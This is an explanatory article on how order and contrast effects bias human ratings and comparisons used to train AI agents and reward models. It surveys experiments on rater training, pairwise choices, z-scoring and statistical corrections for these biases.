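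Participants learned to drive a van around a grid. Most moves took away a point or two, a coin added a point, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep took away 50. Participants then chose between two short paths at a time. The researchers wanted some of them to judge by partial return, the number of points earned along the path, and others to judge by regret, which is how far the path falls short of the best possible play.

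Suppose one path collects three coins and scores 0, but ends so far from the destination that the van can add at most 41 points. Another path scores −3 and ends close enough to add 47. The coin path has the higher partial return, but the other path is better by regret because the van can finish with 44 points instead of 41.

In one experiment, the screen showed each path's partial return or regret, but nobody told participants to use it. In another, participants learned to calculate partial return or regret and practised on 18 pairs, 12 of them with feedback, before judging 50 more. A third experiment changed only the question, from the control "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret.

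Two follow-ups tested training in a different game and new questions in a game with random teleports. With teleports, a path can turn out well by luck, so the researchers added a third rule, expected outcome, which gives a path credit for where it actually ends up. The table shows how often people's choices matched the rule that the researchers were aiming for:

| What changed | Target rule | People (changed, control) | Match in control group | Match after change |
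|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity on screen | Partial return | 39, 42 | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Quantity on screen | Regret | 43, 42 | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Training | Partial return | 10, 10 | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training | Regret | 10, 10 | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10, 10 | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10, 10 | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| New question | Partial return | 9, 9 | 54.8% | 65.2% |
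| New question | Regret | 9, 9 | 69.9% | 68.7% |
| New question, random teleports | Expected outcome | 10, 10 | 67.8% | 69.4% |
| New question, random teleports | Regret | 10, 10 | 65.9% | 61.2% |

Showing the quantity had a large effect for both rules, but it isn't practical because calculating the numbers requires the true reward, which is usually unknown. Training is practical and worked well for partial return. The gain for regret was smaller, about seven percentage points, from a higher starting point.

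The regret training did not carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired people out. People taught regret did find it harder to focus than people taught partial return, but their average difficulty was only 2.4 out of 7, compared with 1.2 (the scale started at 1). The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, so there was also less room to improve.

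Rewording the question had a modest effect for partial return and no clear effect for regret. In the game with teleports, neither question significantly moved people towards its target. By one measure, the question designed for expected outcome ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") significantly moved people towards regret instead.

The researchers also fitted reward functions to the choices and checked how often these led to near-perfect play. Most of the changes helped, including regret training in the new game, even though it had not made people's choices there match the rule more often. But partial-return training in the original game made the results worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this at least partly to a shortage of pairs in which one path reached the destination early. The results improved when they added 50 such pairs, labelled by a program.

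The effect sizes are uncertain. Each trained group had ten people, and the significance tests treat their nearly 500 choices as independent. The trained groups saw a question that named their rule, such as "which path has the highest score so far?", so the results combine the effects of training and wording. In the training experiment, excluding people who failed comprehension or attention checks removed nine of 19 people from the control group but only one of 11 from the regret group. The comprehension test came at the end, so the training may have affected who passed, and the remaining groups may have differed in ways other than their training.

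People can learn to judge a clip by a quantity that belongs to the clip itself, which is encouraging for countering contrast effects. The points a van earns on one path don't depend on the path a rater saw before, so someone who followed partial return perfectly would show no contrast effect. But trained people didn't follow the rule they were taught in about a quarter of choices in the original game, and the researchers did not test whether earlier pairs had influenced those choices.

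Training can also replace the rater's opinion with the designer's. People in the study rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. People taught partial return therefore had mixed feelings about it, yet they followed it in three-quarters of their choices. This does little harm in a game where points define success. No such measure defines a kind or fair chatbot reply, so feedback on calibration items may just teach raters to copy the designer.

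Designers can limit this problem by giving feedback only on items that independent raters agree on. Those raters need to have seen the items in different orders. Otherwise, they could agree because they share a contrast effect, which other raters could then learn from the feedback.

### What raters believe about the agent

An example clip can also change what raters think an agent is capable of. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, asked people to choose between videos of a simulated self-driving car. Each of the 15 pairs showed faster driving in one video and more cautious driving in the other. Both were legal, but the faster driving would be dangerous if the car did it badly. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video.

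People who had watched the crash leaned more towards cautious driving than people who had watched good driving (p = 0.015). In a random pairing of one person from each of these two groups, the person who saw the crash gave the more cautious answers about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no introductory video. Each group had 46 people after exclusions. The analysis used only answers that people were extremely confident about, so the effect on ordinary answers could differ.

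The rating model doesn't explain this result, because the same introductory video came before both options in a pair, and a simple shift in ratings away from the video's quality would have affected both equally. Dandekar and colleagues propose that people judge an action by its advantage under the policy they believe the agent has. For example, a road along a cliff may be the best route for a perfect driver but a terrible one for a clumsy driver. A simpler explanation is that the crash made people think about danger. Participants who saw the crash wrote more negative comments about the car's abilities, so the video changed their opinion of the car. This doesn't prove that their opinion caused their choices.

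A rater's false beliefs about an agent can make the trained agent worse. In a simulation, Dandekar and colleagues trained an agent to cross a grid with cliffs, using choices from an artificial rater. When the agent moved at random half the time, it scored −7.4 on average with a rater that knew this and −8.5 with one that assumed the agent had perfect control over its moves. Accurate beliefs didn't always help, though. When the agent moved at random 10% of the time, it scored 1.5 with the accurate rater and 3.1 with the other.

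Dandekar and colleagues suggest telling raters about an agent's known limits, or showing them its latest behaviour from time to time. These updates could make absolute scores drift if raters' standards rise as the agent improves. Practice clips create a similar risk, because raters who practise on a clumsy agent may assume that the next agent is clumsy too. Designers should therefore tell raters which agents the clips show.

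### When the reference example becomes a bias

A reference clip weakens the previous clip's influence on a rating by adding its own. Brewer (2003) describes an experiment by Marsh and Parducci in which people rated the same behaviours as more moral alongside examples of low morality than alongside examples of high morality. One explanation is that people use an extreme example as their standard of comparison because it stands out from moderate ones.

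This shift in scores matters little if every rater sees the same reference throughout, except in tasks where adding a constant to every score favors longer or shorter episodes. It matters more if the reference changes. With c = 0.3 and k = 0.5, replacing a reference of quality 9 with one of quality 5 raises every score by 0.6 points, so the agent would seem to have improved even if it hadn't changed.

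Two references, one at each end of the scale, are probably safer than a single extreme one. In range-frequency theory, a clip of quality 5 has a range value of 0 among clips of quality 5 to 9, and 1 among clips of quality 1 to 5. If raters also keep references of quality 1 and 9 in mind, the clip's range value is 0.5 in both sets. Its frequency value still depends on the other clips, so some contrast would remain.

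References could also pull scores towards them. *Variations on anchoring* (Bahník, Houdek and colleagues, 2019) replicated an effect in which one numerical estimate draws the next one towards it. *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (Wilson, Houston and colleagues, 1996) found that even an uninformative number can do this if people pay enough attention to it. A reference clip labelled "4" might therefore lead raters to give more 4s. Removing the label would avoid this but give raters less help in using the scale the same way as each other.

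A cheaper option is to warn raters about contrast, but they still won't know how large their own bias is. Suppose a rater scores a clip 1.2 points too low after seeing an excellent one. If the rater adds 2 points to compensate, the score is now 0.8 points too high. Experience doesn't reliably remove order effects either. Zhao and colleagues found assimilation among experienced essay markers.

More specific instructions might work better. Chapman and Johnson (1999) found that asking people to consider how an item differs from an anchor reduced the anchor's pull (*Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values*). The same instruction could make contrast worse, because the rater already exaggerates the difference between one clip and the last. Asking what the two clips have in common might help more, but this too would need testing with people who rate agents.

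## Does asking for comparisons instead of scores avoid the problem?

Asking raters to pick the better of two items removes any bias that affects both items equally. If seeing an excellent clip makes a rater harsher, they judge both clips on the next screen more harshly, and the better one still tends to win. Comparisons don't remove biases that favour one of the two items, and they show little about how much better the winner is.

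### Why the shift cancels

The formula given earlier for turning choices into rewards is called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose the previous screen changes the rater's impression of both A and B by s points. Then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−((r_A + s) − (r_B + s))) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The shift s cancels in a comparison, whatever its size, because it affects both clips equally. With c = 0.3 and m = 5, clips of quality 6 and 5 look like 4.8 and 3.8 after a clip of quality 9, and like 7.2 and 6.2 after a clip of quality 1. The gap is one point in both cases, so the rater picks the better clip about 73% of the time. If the same two clips were scored separately, the scores could put them in the wrong order. A rater's severity and slow drift also cancel in a comparison.

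Comparisons avoid the problem only if the rater views both clips together. If the clips play one after the other, the first can change how good the second looks. Suppose a clip of quality 8 follows an average clip of quality 5, and so looks like an 8. If a clip of quality 8.5 comes next, it looks like 8.5 − 0.3 × (8 − 5) = 7.6, so the rater prefers the worse clip. This effect favours the first clip when both are good and the second when both are poor. Playing the clips at the same time, or letting raters replay them, should help. Randomising which comes first stops the effect from consistently favouring one kind of behaviour.

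### Biases that don't cancel

When two items share a screen, the rater may judge each one against the other:

y_A = q_A − c(q_B − m)
y_B = q_B − c(q_A − m)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

y_A − y_B = (1 + c)(q_A − q_B)

A true gap of d therefore looks like (1 + c)d. With c = 0.3, a two-point gap looks like 2.6 points. The order is still right, and the exaggeration can help a rater who only has to choose the better item. A one-point gap looks like 1.3 points, which raises the chance of a correct choice from 73% to 79%. A reward model fitted to such choices would make every gap 30% too large. In training, this has the same effect as cutting by about a quarter the penalty for departing from the starting policy, which developers usually tune anyway.

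The exaggeration matters more if the rater scores each item and the developer compares scores from different screens. Each score then depends on the other item on the screen, just as it would if that item had been shown first.

The previous screen can also change which qualities a rater notices. Suppose reply A scores 8 for accuracy and 4 for warmth, and reply B scores 5 and 8. A rater who weights the two qualities equally values A at 6 and B at 6.5, and picks A about 38% of the time. If the previous screen contained an embarrassing factual error, the rater might give accuracy 70% of the weight. A is then worth 6.8 and B 5.9, and the rater picks A about 71% of the time. Comparing the replies doesn't cancel this effect, because the new weights raise A's value and lower B's.

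Psychologists have found a related effect, background contrast, in consumer choices. In *Preference Dynamics in Sequential Consumer Choice with Defaults*, 2,391 people chose between two hotels in Toronto and then between two in Montreal. The extra price of the better hotel in Toronto substantially changed the share of people who chose the more expensive one in Montreal. The usual explanation, given in *Multialternative Decision by Sampling*, is that people learn a going rate from earlier choices. Someone who has just seen extra computer memory at $0.22 per kilobyte is likely to find $2.50 expensive. A rater could similarly learn a going rate for trading accuracy against warmth, though neither work tested raters of AI.

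An answer's position can also affect whether a rater picks it. In *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025), an AI rater agreed with people's choices 63.0% of the time when the answer people preferred came first and 69.3% when it came second. This implies the AI rater picked the second answer about 53% of the time overall. Developers can show an AI rater each pair in both orders and average the verdicts. Human raters might remember the pair, so randomising the positions is easier with them.

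### Several translations on one screen

The most direct measurement of contrast between items on the same screen comes from a study of translation. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators marked the errors in Japanese translations of English news, social media posts and narrated videos, then scored each translation from 0 to 100. The screen showed one to four translations of the same document side by side.

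Each document had twelve translations: nine by machines, one by a person and two duplicates. A translator scored all twelve versions of a document in a single layout and could go back and change earlier scores. Two separate groups of translators each did all the scoring, so the researchers could measure how much translators disagreed with each other and with themselves.

| Translations on screen | Seconds per segment | Average difference between two translators' scores | Average difference between one translator's scores for duplicates | Errors marked per segment |
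|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 | 20.0 | 9.7 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 1.6 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations per screen, which cut the time per segment (roughly a paragraph) by 31% and brought different translators' scores closer together. However, individual translators were no more consistent with themselves, and with two translations on screen they were less consistent than with one. Showing three saved almost half the time for news but none for social media posts.

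Translators marked fewer errors per segment when they saw several translations together, although the researchers had expected that an error in one translation would help people spot errors in the others. Some of the time saving may come from marking fewer errors. The translators also gave higher scores when they saw more translations. The ten translations averaged about 73 with one on screen and 77 with three, so scores from different layouts aren't interchangeable.

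Zouhar and colleagues measured contrast by comparing the scores that a system's translations received beside stronger and weaker neighbours. Stronger neighbours lowered a score by about 0.5 points out of 100 on average. All six estimates showed contrast, ranging from 0.2 to 1.4 points depending on the number of translations and the measure of the neighbours' strength. The paper doesn't give the gap between the stronger and weaker neighbours, but if it were, say, ten points, c would be only about 0.05.

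The true effect could be somewhat larger. The researchers measured how strong the neighbours were by their scores, and a translator in a generous mood would raise every score on the screen. The neighbours would then look stronger when the target's score was also higher, which would hide some of the contrast. Still, the effect is small compared with the 17-point average difference between two translators, and choosing the neighbours at random kept it from consistently favouring one system. The study didn't measure contrast with the previous screen.

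Other results fit the idea that comparisons cancel shifts shared by all the scores on a screen. With three translations per screen, scores differed by 12.9 points on average within a screen and by 17.8 points between screens. A passing mood would produce this pattern because it affects a whole screen at once, but so would assimilation, if translators pulled the scores on each screen towards one another. Position on the screen made very little difference.

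In a separate, smaller test, translators scored one translation at a time, which allowed a comparison between an older scoring method and the new one. The older scale described four points, while the new one described five bands, such as 45–60 for a translation "usable only after substantial revision". With the new scale, the average difference between two translators' scores fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points. Translators preferred it but took longer, at 167 seconds per segment instead of 151. The paper says the ranking of the systems became more stable, but its figures show almost no change (0.964 before and 0.962 after).

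This is some evidence for the written descriptions discussed in the previous section. However, the researchers changed the instructions, tutorial and scale together, so the improvement could have come from any of them. They also did not test whether the new method reduced contrast effects.

### Choices against scores

In *JUDGMENTBENCH* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), comparisons beat scores by a much wider margin. The researchers had a language model write "excellent", "good" and "intermediate" answers to 30 legal tasks. For each task, a lawyer either scored three answers against a rubric (a list of criteria worth points) or chose the better answer in each of the three possible pairs. The 51 lawyers gave 1,539 scores and made 1,530 choices.

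The order implied by the choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The rubric scores had an average correlation of 0.150. Choosing was also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes compared with 4.7 for scoring.

The two methods differed much less on individual judgments. Lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 66.9% of the time, and the rubric gave it the higher score 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The 0.908 is high because it pools about 17 choices for each pair of quality levels in each task. If each choice is independently right 66.9% of the time, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, but pooling doesn't correct a rubric that gives points for the wrong things.

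Length explains much of the lawyers' success. The better answer was the longer one in 99.3% of pairs. In a follow-up, Yang and colleagues rewrote the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 of these pairs. They picked the excellent answer 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3% in the original pairs. If being longer helped the excellent answers as much as being shorter hurt them, lawyers would pick them about 57% of the time at equal length. Length would then account for about 66% of their original margin above 50%. Favoring longer answers isn't necessarily bias, because longer legal answers can be better.

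The study also provides little evidence about overall scores such as "4 out of 5". The lawyers added up points for separate criteria, and two answers got the same points on a criterion about three-quarters of the time. A single overall score might have done better than these rubrics.

*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared choices with overall scores more closely. Fifteen experts judged Chinese paintings on qualities such as composition and brush technique, both by scoring them from 1 to 5 and by choosing between two at a time. On a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1, the experts' rankings reached 0.795 when they came from choices and 0.697 when they came from scores. Each expert made about 12 times as many choices as scores, but the advantage of choices remained when the researchers equalised the numbers.

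Differences in severity can't explain this result, because a strict expert and a lenient one can still rank the paintings identically. The result could come from contrast, drift, or the many ties that a five-point scale produces, but the researchers did not test which.

In translation, the benefit depended on what people did with the two versions. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same professional translators mark errors in one translation at a time, mark errors in two side by side, and simply say which of two was better. The table shows agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect:

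| Task | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Marking errors in one translation | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Marking errors in two side by side | 0.25 | 0.36 |
| Choosing the better of two | 0.24 | 0.24 |

Choosing the better translation without marking errors barely improved agreement, although Song and colleagues estimate that it costs about a third less. Marking errors in two translations side by side made people much more consistent. When both translations contained the same error, translators working from Chinese marked the same words in both 67.5% of the time, up from 26.8% when they had marked the same texts one at a time the year before. Consistency also rose, to 46.9%, for translations that were not shown together, which suggests that practice explains part of the improvement.

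### How repeatable are comparisons?

People often change their minds about comparisons. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own questions and judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same reply both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68.0%). The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one reply "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

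If every pair had a favourite that was chosen 80% of the time, people would pick the same reply twice in 68% of cases (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). So the result is consistent with fairly strong preferences and some noise. We can't tell from this result whether the previous screen caused any of the changes. We also can't tell whether scores would have been more repeatable, because nobody scored the replies separately.

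*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* argues that people often construct a preference when asked for one. Someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference, and training on it can be reasonable. The paper also describes a classic finding that people can choose A over B but give B the higher score. So people's choices don't always match the scores they would have given without the contrast effect.

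### What a choice leaves out

Suppose one version of a chatbot corrects a dangerous factual error on one question, and another version improves the wording of an answer to a different question. Raters always prefer the improved answer to the original. Their choices look the same in both cases, although the factual correction matters far more. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, proved that no method using only such choices can reliably find the version people would prefer overall. They collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would pay for better answers, and found that adding this information to training improved results on later tests.

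The Bradley–Terry model estimates the size of the gap between two options only from how consistently raters choose one over the other. It may therefore estimate a large gap when everyone prefers a trivial improvement, and no gap when an important but difficult question splits raters evenly. A choice between two options also can't show that both are terrible.

Asking whether A is "slightly" or "much" better restores some of this information, but it may also bring back contrast effects, because a large gap may seem slight after an enormous one. Another option is to combine choices with a few scores. Zhao, Lin and colleagues used the choices to order the paintings, then placed them on the five-point scale using reference paintings whose scores the experts largely agreed on. The reference paintings reduced the average difference between two ways of calculating the final scores from 0.28 points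 to 0.16. As with calibration items, the experts who set the reference scores need to have seen the paintings in different orders.

### Pairs from live feedback

A live agent does one thing at a time, so raters usually have no second clip to compare with the first. Ji and Chen made pairs from live scores instead, using the five-second limit described earlier. Ten scores fit into five seconds, which gives 45 pairs, and they counted a pair as a tie if its scores differed by less than 5% of the scale.

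Asking for comparisons removes slow drift, because a rater's standard hardly changes in five seconds. It doesn't remove contrast between successive actions, because each action in a pair followed a different one. Suppose four successive actions have qualities of 1, 5, 9 and 6. With c = 0.3 and m = 5, the second gets 6.2 and the last gets 4.8, so comparing them trains the reward model to rate the worse action higher.

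In all three games, agents trained on these pairs outperformed agents trained directly on the scores when the feedback came from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests. With feedback from all 50 people, the agents trained on pairs did slightly worse in one game, a treasure hunt.

Ji and Chen then fitted a separate reward model to each person's pairs and had all 50 models vote on which behaviour was better. This worked best in every game, and in two of them it beat rewards designed by experts. Voting might reduce contrast effects as well as other errors, because each person had guided a different agent and so had seen different actions beforehand, much as if each had rated clips in a different random order.

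### Learning from the order of ratings

A developer can also keep the ratings but ignore the distances between them. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* introduced R4, which does this. R4 takes one clip from each rating category, such as bad, neutral and good, and has the reward model predict the total reward for each clip. It then ranks the predictions and adjusts the model to bring those ranks closer to the ratings.

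For example, suppose three clips have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, but the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The error is the average squared difference between the ratings and the ranks, (1 + 0 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67. It is zero when the order is right, however far apart the predicted rewards are. The researchers proved that if the ratings contain no errors, R4 accepts every reward function that puts the categories in the right order and rejects all others.

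R4 therefore doesn't need the step from "bad" to "neutral" to equal the step from "neutral" to "good", but it does need clips to be in the right categories. If contrast puts a better clip in a lower category than a worse one, R4 learns the wrong order from that pair.

According to the researchers' analysis, when ratings contain errors, R4 tends towards the average rating for each clip, so it can still learn the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average. Separate random orders make this likely. Without them, the averages can be in the wrong order, as in the earlier driving example, and R4 would learn that order.

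The human ratings mentioned earlier came from eight people. They rated clips of a simulated robot arm, a hopping robot or both, and chose how many categories to use. Agents trained with R4 earned an average of 1,410 points on the hopping task, against 724 with an older method that tries to fit each category to a fixed range of rewards. R4 also did better with the robot arm. Both methods used the same ratings, so the advantage came from how R4 learned from them. The researchers did not measure contrast effects, so the advantage may be unrelated to them.

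## Can biased scores be corrected after they are collected?

Developers can correct scores for contrast if they know what each rater saw beforehand and how strongly it affected the rating. The most common corrections make strict and generous raters comparable, or give less weight to unreliable ones. They use neither piece of information, so they leave the contrast effect in the scores.

### Giving every rater the same average

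The usual way to put raters on the same scale is to convert each rater's scores to z-scores:

z = (score − the rater's average) / the rater's standard deviation

Every rater then has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose two raters watch clips of quality 9, 6, 2 and 5, in that order. Both have c = 0.3 and m = 5, but one is a point stricter than the other:

| Quality of clip | Score from first rater | Score from stricter rater | z-score for both |
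|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9.0 | 8.0 | 1.40 |
| 6 | 4.8 | 3.8 | −0.21 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 0.7 | −1.40 |
| 5 | 5.9 | 4.9 | 0.21 |

The z-scores are identical, so the difference in severity is gone. But the clip of quality 5 still scores higher than the clip of quality 6, because it followed a poor clip and the other followed an excellent one. Converting to z-scores can't fix this, because it subtracts the same average from all of a rater's scores and divides them all by the same number, which never changes their order.

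Z-scores remove a small part of the contrast effect. A rater's usual level, m, adds the same amount (c × m) to every score after the first. Z-scoring removes this constant, so two raters who expect different standards become comparable. The part of the effect that depends on the previous clip remains.

Z-scores can also erase real differences. Suppose one rater sees clips of quality 1, 2 and 3, another sees clips of quality 7, 8 and 9, and both score them perfectly. Both raters' z-scores are −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A reward model trained on them would learn to rank the clip of quality 3 above the clip of quality 8. This could easily happen if one group of raters scores an agent's early clips and another group scores its late ones, or if each person gives live feedback to a different agent. Z-scores are safe only if every rater sees a similar mix of good and bad behaviour.

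Updating the average during the session adds another contrast effect to the scores. If a program subtracts the average of a rater's last 20 scores from each new one, the same clip gets a lower value after good clips than after bad ones.

### Do z-scores make results more repeatable?

*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) tested z-scores on nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations. Professional translators marked the errors in each translation, and a formula turned these into a score. Three translators rated every translation, so the researchers could simulate many smaller studies by drawing different subsets of the ratings.

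They then measured how often two studies with the same design agreed. Suppose one study finds that system A is significantly better than B, and C significantly better than D. A second study agrees if it ranks both pairs in the same order, even if its own differences aren't significant, and disagrees if it reverses either pair. The stable ranking probability is the share of pairs of studies in which the second agrees with the first.

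Z-scores gave the most stable rankings, but often by a small margin when the rest of the design was good. They helped much more when some translators did far more of the work than others, or when the researchers assigned translations to translators without grouping. Riley and colleagues recommend z-scores only weakly because the largest gains came in designs they advise against.

They strongly recommend having one translator rate all the systems' translations of the same text. For English to German, this roughly doubled the stability compared with no grouping. A strict translator lowers every system's score, so the comparison between systems stays fair. The order within each group should still be random, because if system B always came straight after an excellent system A, contrast would lower B's scores every time.

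A stable ranking can still be wrong. In that example, every repetition of the study would underrate B, and the stable ranking probability could be close to 100%. Riley and colleagues acknowledge that making a ranking less variable could move it away from the true one. Their raters were all experts, and z-scores might help more with untrained people, who may differ more in how they use a scale.

### Rescaling live scores

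Z-scores are awkward to use in live training because the program needs a rater's average before the session ends. Yu and colleagues developed STEADY, a method that adapts to each rater's use of the scale as the scores arrive.

To measure how consistently people score, the researchers first had 90 crowdworkers watch 100 three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button, then watch the same clips again without being told they were repeats. Half of the workers scored each clip from 0 to 10, and the others rated it good or bad. Workers using the 0–10 scale gave the same score both times for only 25.2% of clips. Their two scores were within one point for 58.2% and within two points for 77.7%. The good-or-bad ratings matched for 76.3%.

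A two-point margin is generous, since two scores picked at random from 0 to 10 would fall within it about 40% of the time. Two random good-or-bad verdicts would match even more often, 50% of the time, so the 0–10 scores don't look less reliable than the verdicts by this standard.

Many people's standards also drifted. On the second viewing, 48 of the 90 people gave noticeably higher ratings on average, and 26 gave noticeably lower ones. Calculating z-scores separately for each half of the session would remove this drift, and would be fair here because both halves contained the same clips. But if an agent had improved between the halves, this would remove the improvement too.

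STEADY sorts a person's scores into a positive group and a negative group. It first splits the initial 20 scores by whether they are above that person's average. Each later score joins whichever group keeps the two further apart, measured by how far the scores in one group would have to move, on average, to match the other. If a score could plausibly belong to either group, STEADY also swaps the lowest positive score with the highest negative one. A 4 can therefore count as positive from someone who rarely goes above 5 and negative from someone who usually gives 8s.

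Each score also gets a weight, which is larger if the score is further from the opposite group than its own group's average is, and smaller if it is nearer. The learning program receives this weight, with a plus or minus sign, instead of the original score.

To test STEADY, Yu and colleagues used TAMER to train a separate robot policy on each person's feedback, and ran each policy ten times on the real robot. The total reward for a run could be anywhere from −50 to 14. STEADY beat all the alternatives:

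| Feedback given to TAMER | Average reward below STEADY |
|---|---|
| Good-or-bad verdicts | 4.22 |
| Scores, with anything above 5 counted as good | 4.99 |
| Raw scores minus 5 | 5.12 |
| Scores, with anything above the person's recent average counted as good | 6.07 |

The method that used a recent average did worst, even though the researchers chose its length (20 scores) after trying lengths from 1 to 200. Such a method is bound to label some actions bad, even in a run of good ones. The result fits the warning about moving averages, but the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

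STEADY doesn't correct for contrast because it ignores which clip came before. Contrast can give an action of quality 6 a score of 4.8 and an action of quality 5 a score of 6.2. If the boundary between the groups is about 5.5, STEADY labels the better action bad and the worse one good. The repeated scores can't reveal contrast either, because the clips were shown in the same order each time.

### Undoing the shift

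A correction for contrast has to depend on the previous item. Rearranging the rating model gives a simple one:

estimated quality = score − a + c × (estimated quality of previous item − m)

The first rater's scores in the z-score example were 9, 4.8, 1.7 and 5.9. The first clip had nothing before it, so its estimate is 9. The second is 4.8 + 0.3 × (9 − 5) = 6. The third is 1.7 + 0.3 × (6 − 5) = 2, and the fourth is 5.9 + 0.3 × (2 − 5) = 5. These estimates match the true qualities, and the second clip again ranks above the fourth.

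Real scores also contain noise, which this correction carries into later estimates. If the estimate for one clip is a point too high, the next will be 0.3 points too high, the one after that 0.09, and so on. In a long session, this raises the variance of the errors by about 10%. But if the clips are in random order, contrast also adds variance to uncorrected scores. If the clips' qualities have a standard deviation of 2, the correction reduces the total error as long as the rater's other noise has a standard deviation below about 1.9. So correction is usually worthwhile when c is known.

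Other raters' scores for the previous clip can make the correction more accurate. If many raters have scored that clip, each after seeing a different one, their average is a better guide to its quality than one rater's score.

### What happens if the correction is wrong

The calculation above used the true value of c. In practice developers have to estimate it, and a wrong value can do more harm than no correction. Suppose a clip of quality 5 follows one of quality 9, and the developer assumes that c is 0.3. The correction adds 1.2 points whatever the truth is:

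| True c | Error before correction | Error after correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −1.2 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | +0.4 |
| 0.15 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| 0.1 | −0.4 | +0.8 |
| 0 | 0 | +1.2 |
| −0.3 | +1.2 | +2.4 |

In the last row, the raters show assimilation. Their scores were already too high after a good clip, and the correction doubles the error from 1.2 points to 2.4. In general, the correction helps only if the assumed c has the right sign and is less than twice the true value.

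The experienced essay markers in Zhao and colleagues' study showed assimilation, so a correction for contrast would have made their marks worse. The strength of the effect also varied widely between markers, so even a correction with the right sign and average strength would have overcorrected some markers' scores. The students in Huang and colleagues' study showed a net effect close to zero, so there was little to correct overall.

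When the estimate is uncertain, it is safer to correct by less than the full estimate. A developer who estimates c at 0.3 but uses 0.15 removes only half of the bias if the estimate is right, but avoids making the bias worse as long as the true value is at least 0.075. A smaller correction still increases the bias if the estimate has the wrong sign.

### What can reveal the size of the effect

Developers can't estimate c from some datasets, however large. Suppose raters watch clips from an agent in training order, and their scores rise by 0.7 points per clip. The agent might be improving by 1 point per clip with c = 0.3, by 0.7 points with no order effect (c = 0), or by 0.5 points with assimilation (c = −0.4). All three would produce the same scores from the second clip on, so a developer can't tell which is right from these scores alone.

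Showing clips in random order separates contrast effects from differences in clip quality. If different raters see the same clip after different clips, and it scores lower after good clips than after bad ones, its quality can't be the reason. Repeating a clip for one rater without telling them can provide the same evidence if a different clip comes before it each time. Calibration items can too, if they are placed after both good and bad clips.

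Estimating c for one person takes many ratings. If the clips' qualities have a standard deviation of 2 and the rater's noise has a standard deviation of 1.5, fifty ratings would give an estimate with a margin of error of about 0.2 either way, which is too wide to tell a c of 0.3 from one of 0.15. Pooling 500 ratings from ten people would cut the margin to about 0.07, but would only estimate their average c. A common compromise in statistics is to move each person's estimate towards the group's average, and further for people who gave fewer ratings.

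Using the previous score in place of the previous item's quality can be misleading, even though every dataset of scores contains it. Generous raters give high scores one after another and strict raters give low ones, so their pooled scores look like assimilation even if no rater shows any. Subtracting each rater's average fixes this but creates a small false contrast effect, so an unbiased rater would appear to have a c of about 0.1 in sessions of ten ratings. The previous score can also pull the next one toward it, as it did in Huang and colleagues' face ratings, and a single number can't separate this effect from contrast.

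If a dataset doesn't record what each rater saw before a given item, a researcher may be able to reconstruct it by using timestamps and rater IDs to put each rater's items in order. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets often include timestamps but less reliably identify the rater. Even with both, the reconstructed order would miss any items the rater judged in between that never entered the dataset.

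### Inferring impressions from the whole sequence

The correction above uses earlier items to adjust later scores, but later scores can also help correct earlier ones. If an ordinary clip gets a surprisingly low score from a rater who tends to show contrast, the clip before it was probably better than its own score suggests.

In *Decontaminating Human Judgments by Removing Sequential Dependencies* (2010), Mozer, Pashler and colleagues treated a person's true impressions as hidden values and looked for the sequence of impressions that best explained the whole sequence of responses. When people estimated lengths, the method cut the error in their estimates by more than 20%.

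The researchers knew the true lengths, so they could learn from the data how earlier items affected later responses instead of assuming a direction. Assimilation dominated in this task, so a method that assumed contrast would have increased the error. The result shows that correcting order effects can work, but it doesn't show how well correction would work for contrast or for judgements as complex as the quality of an agent's play.

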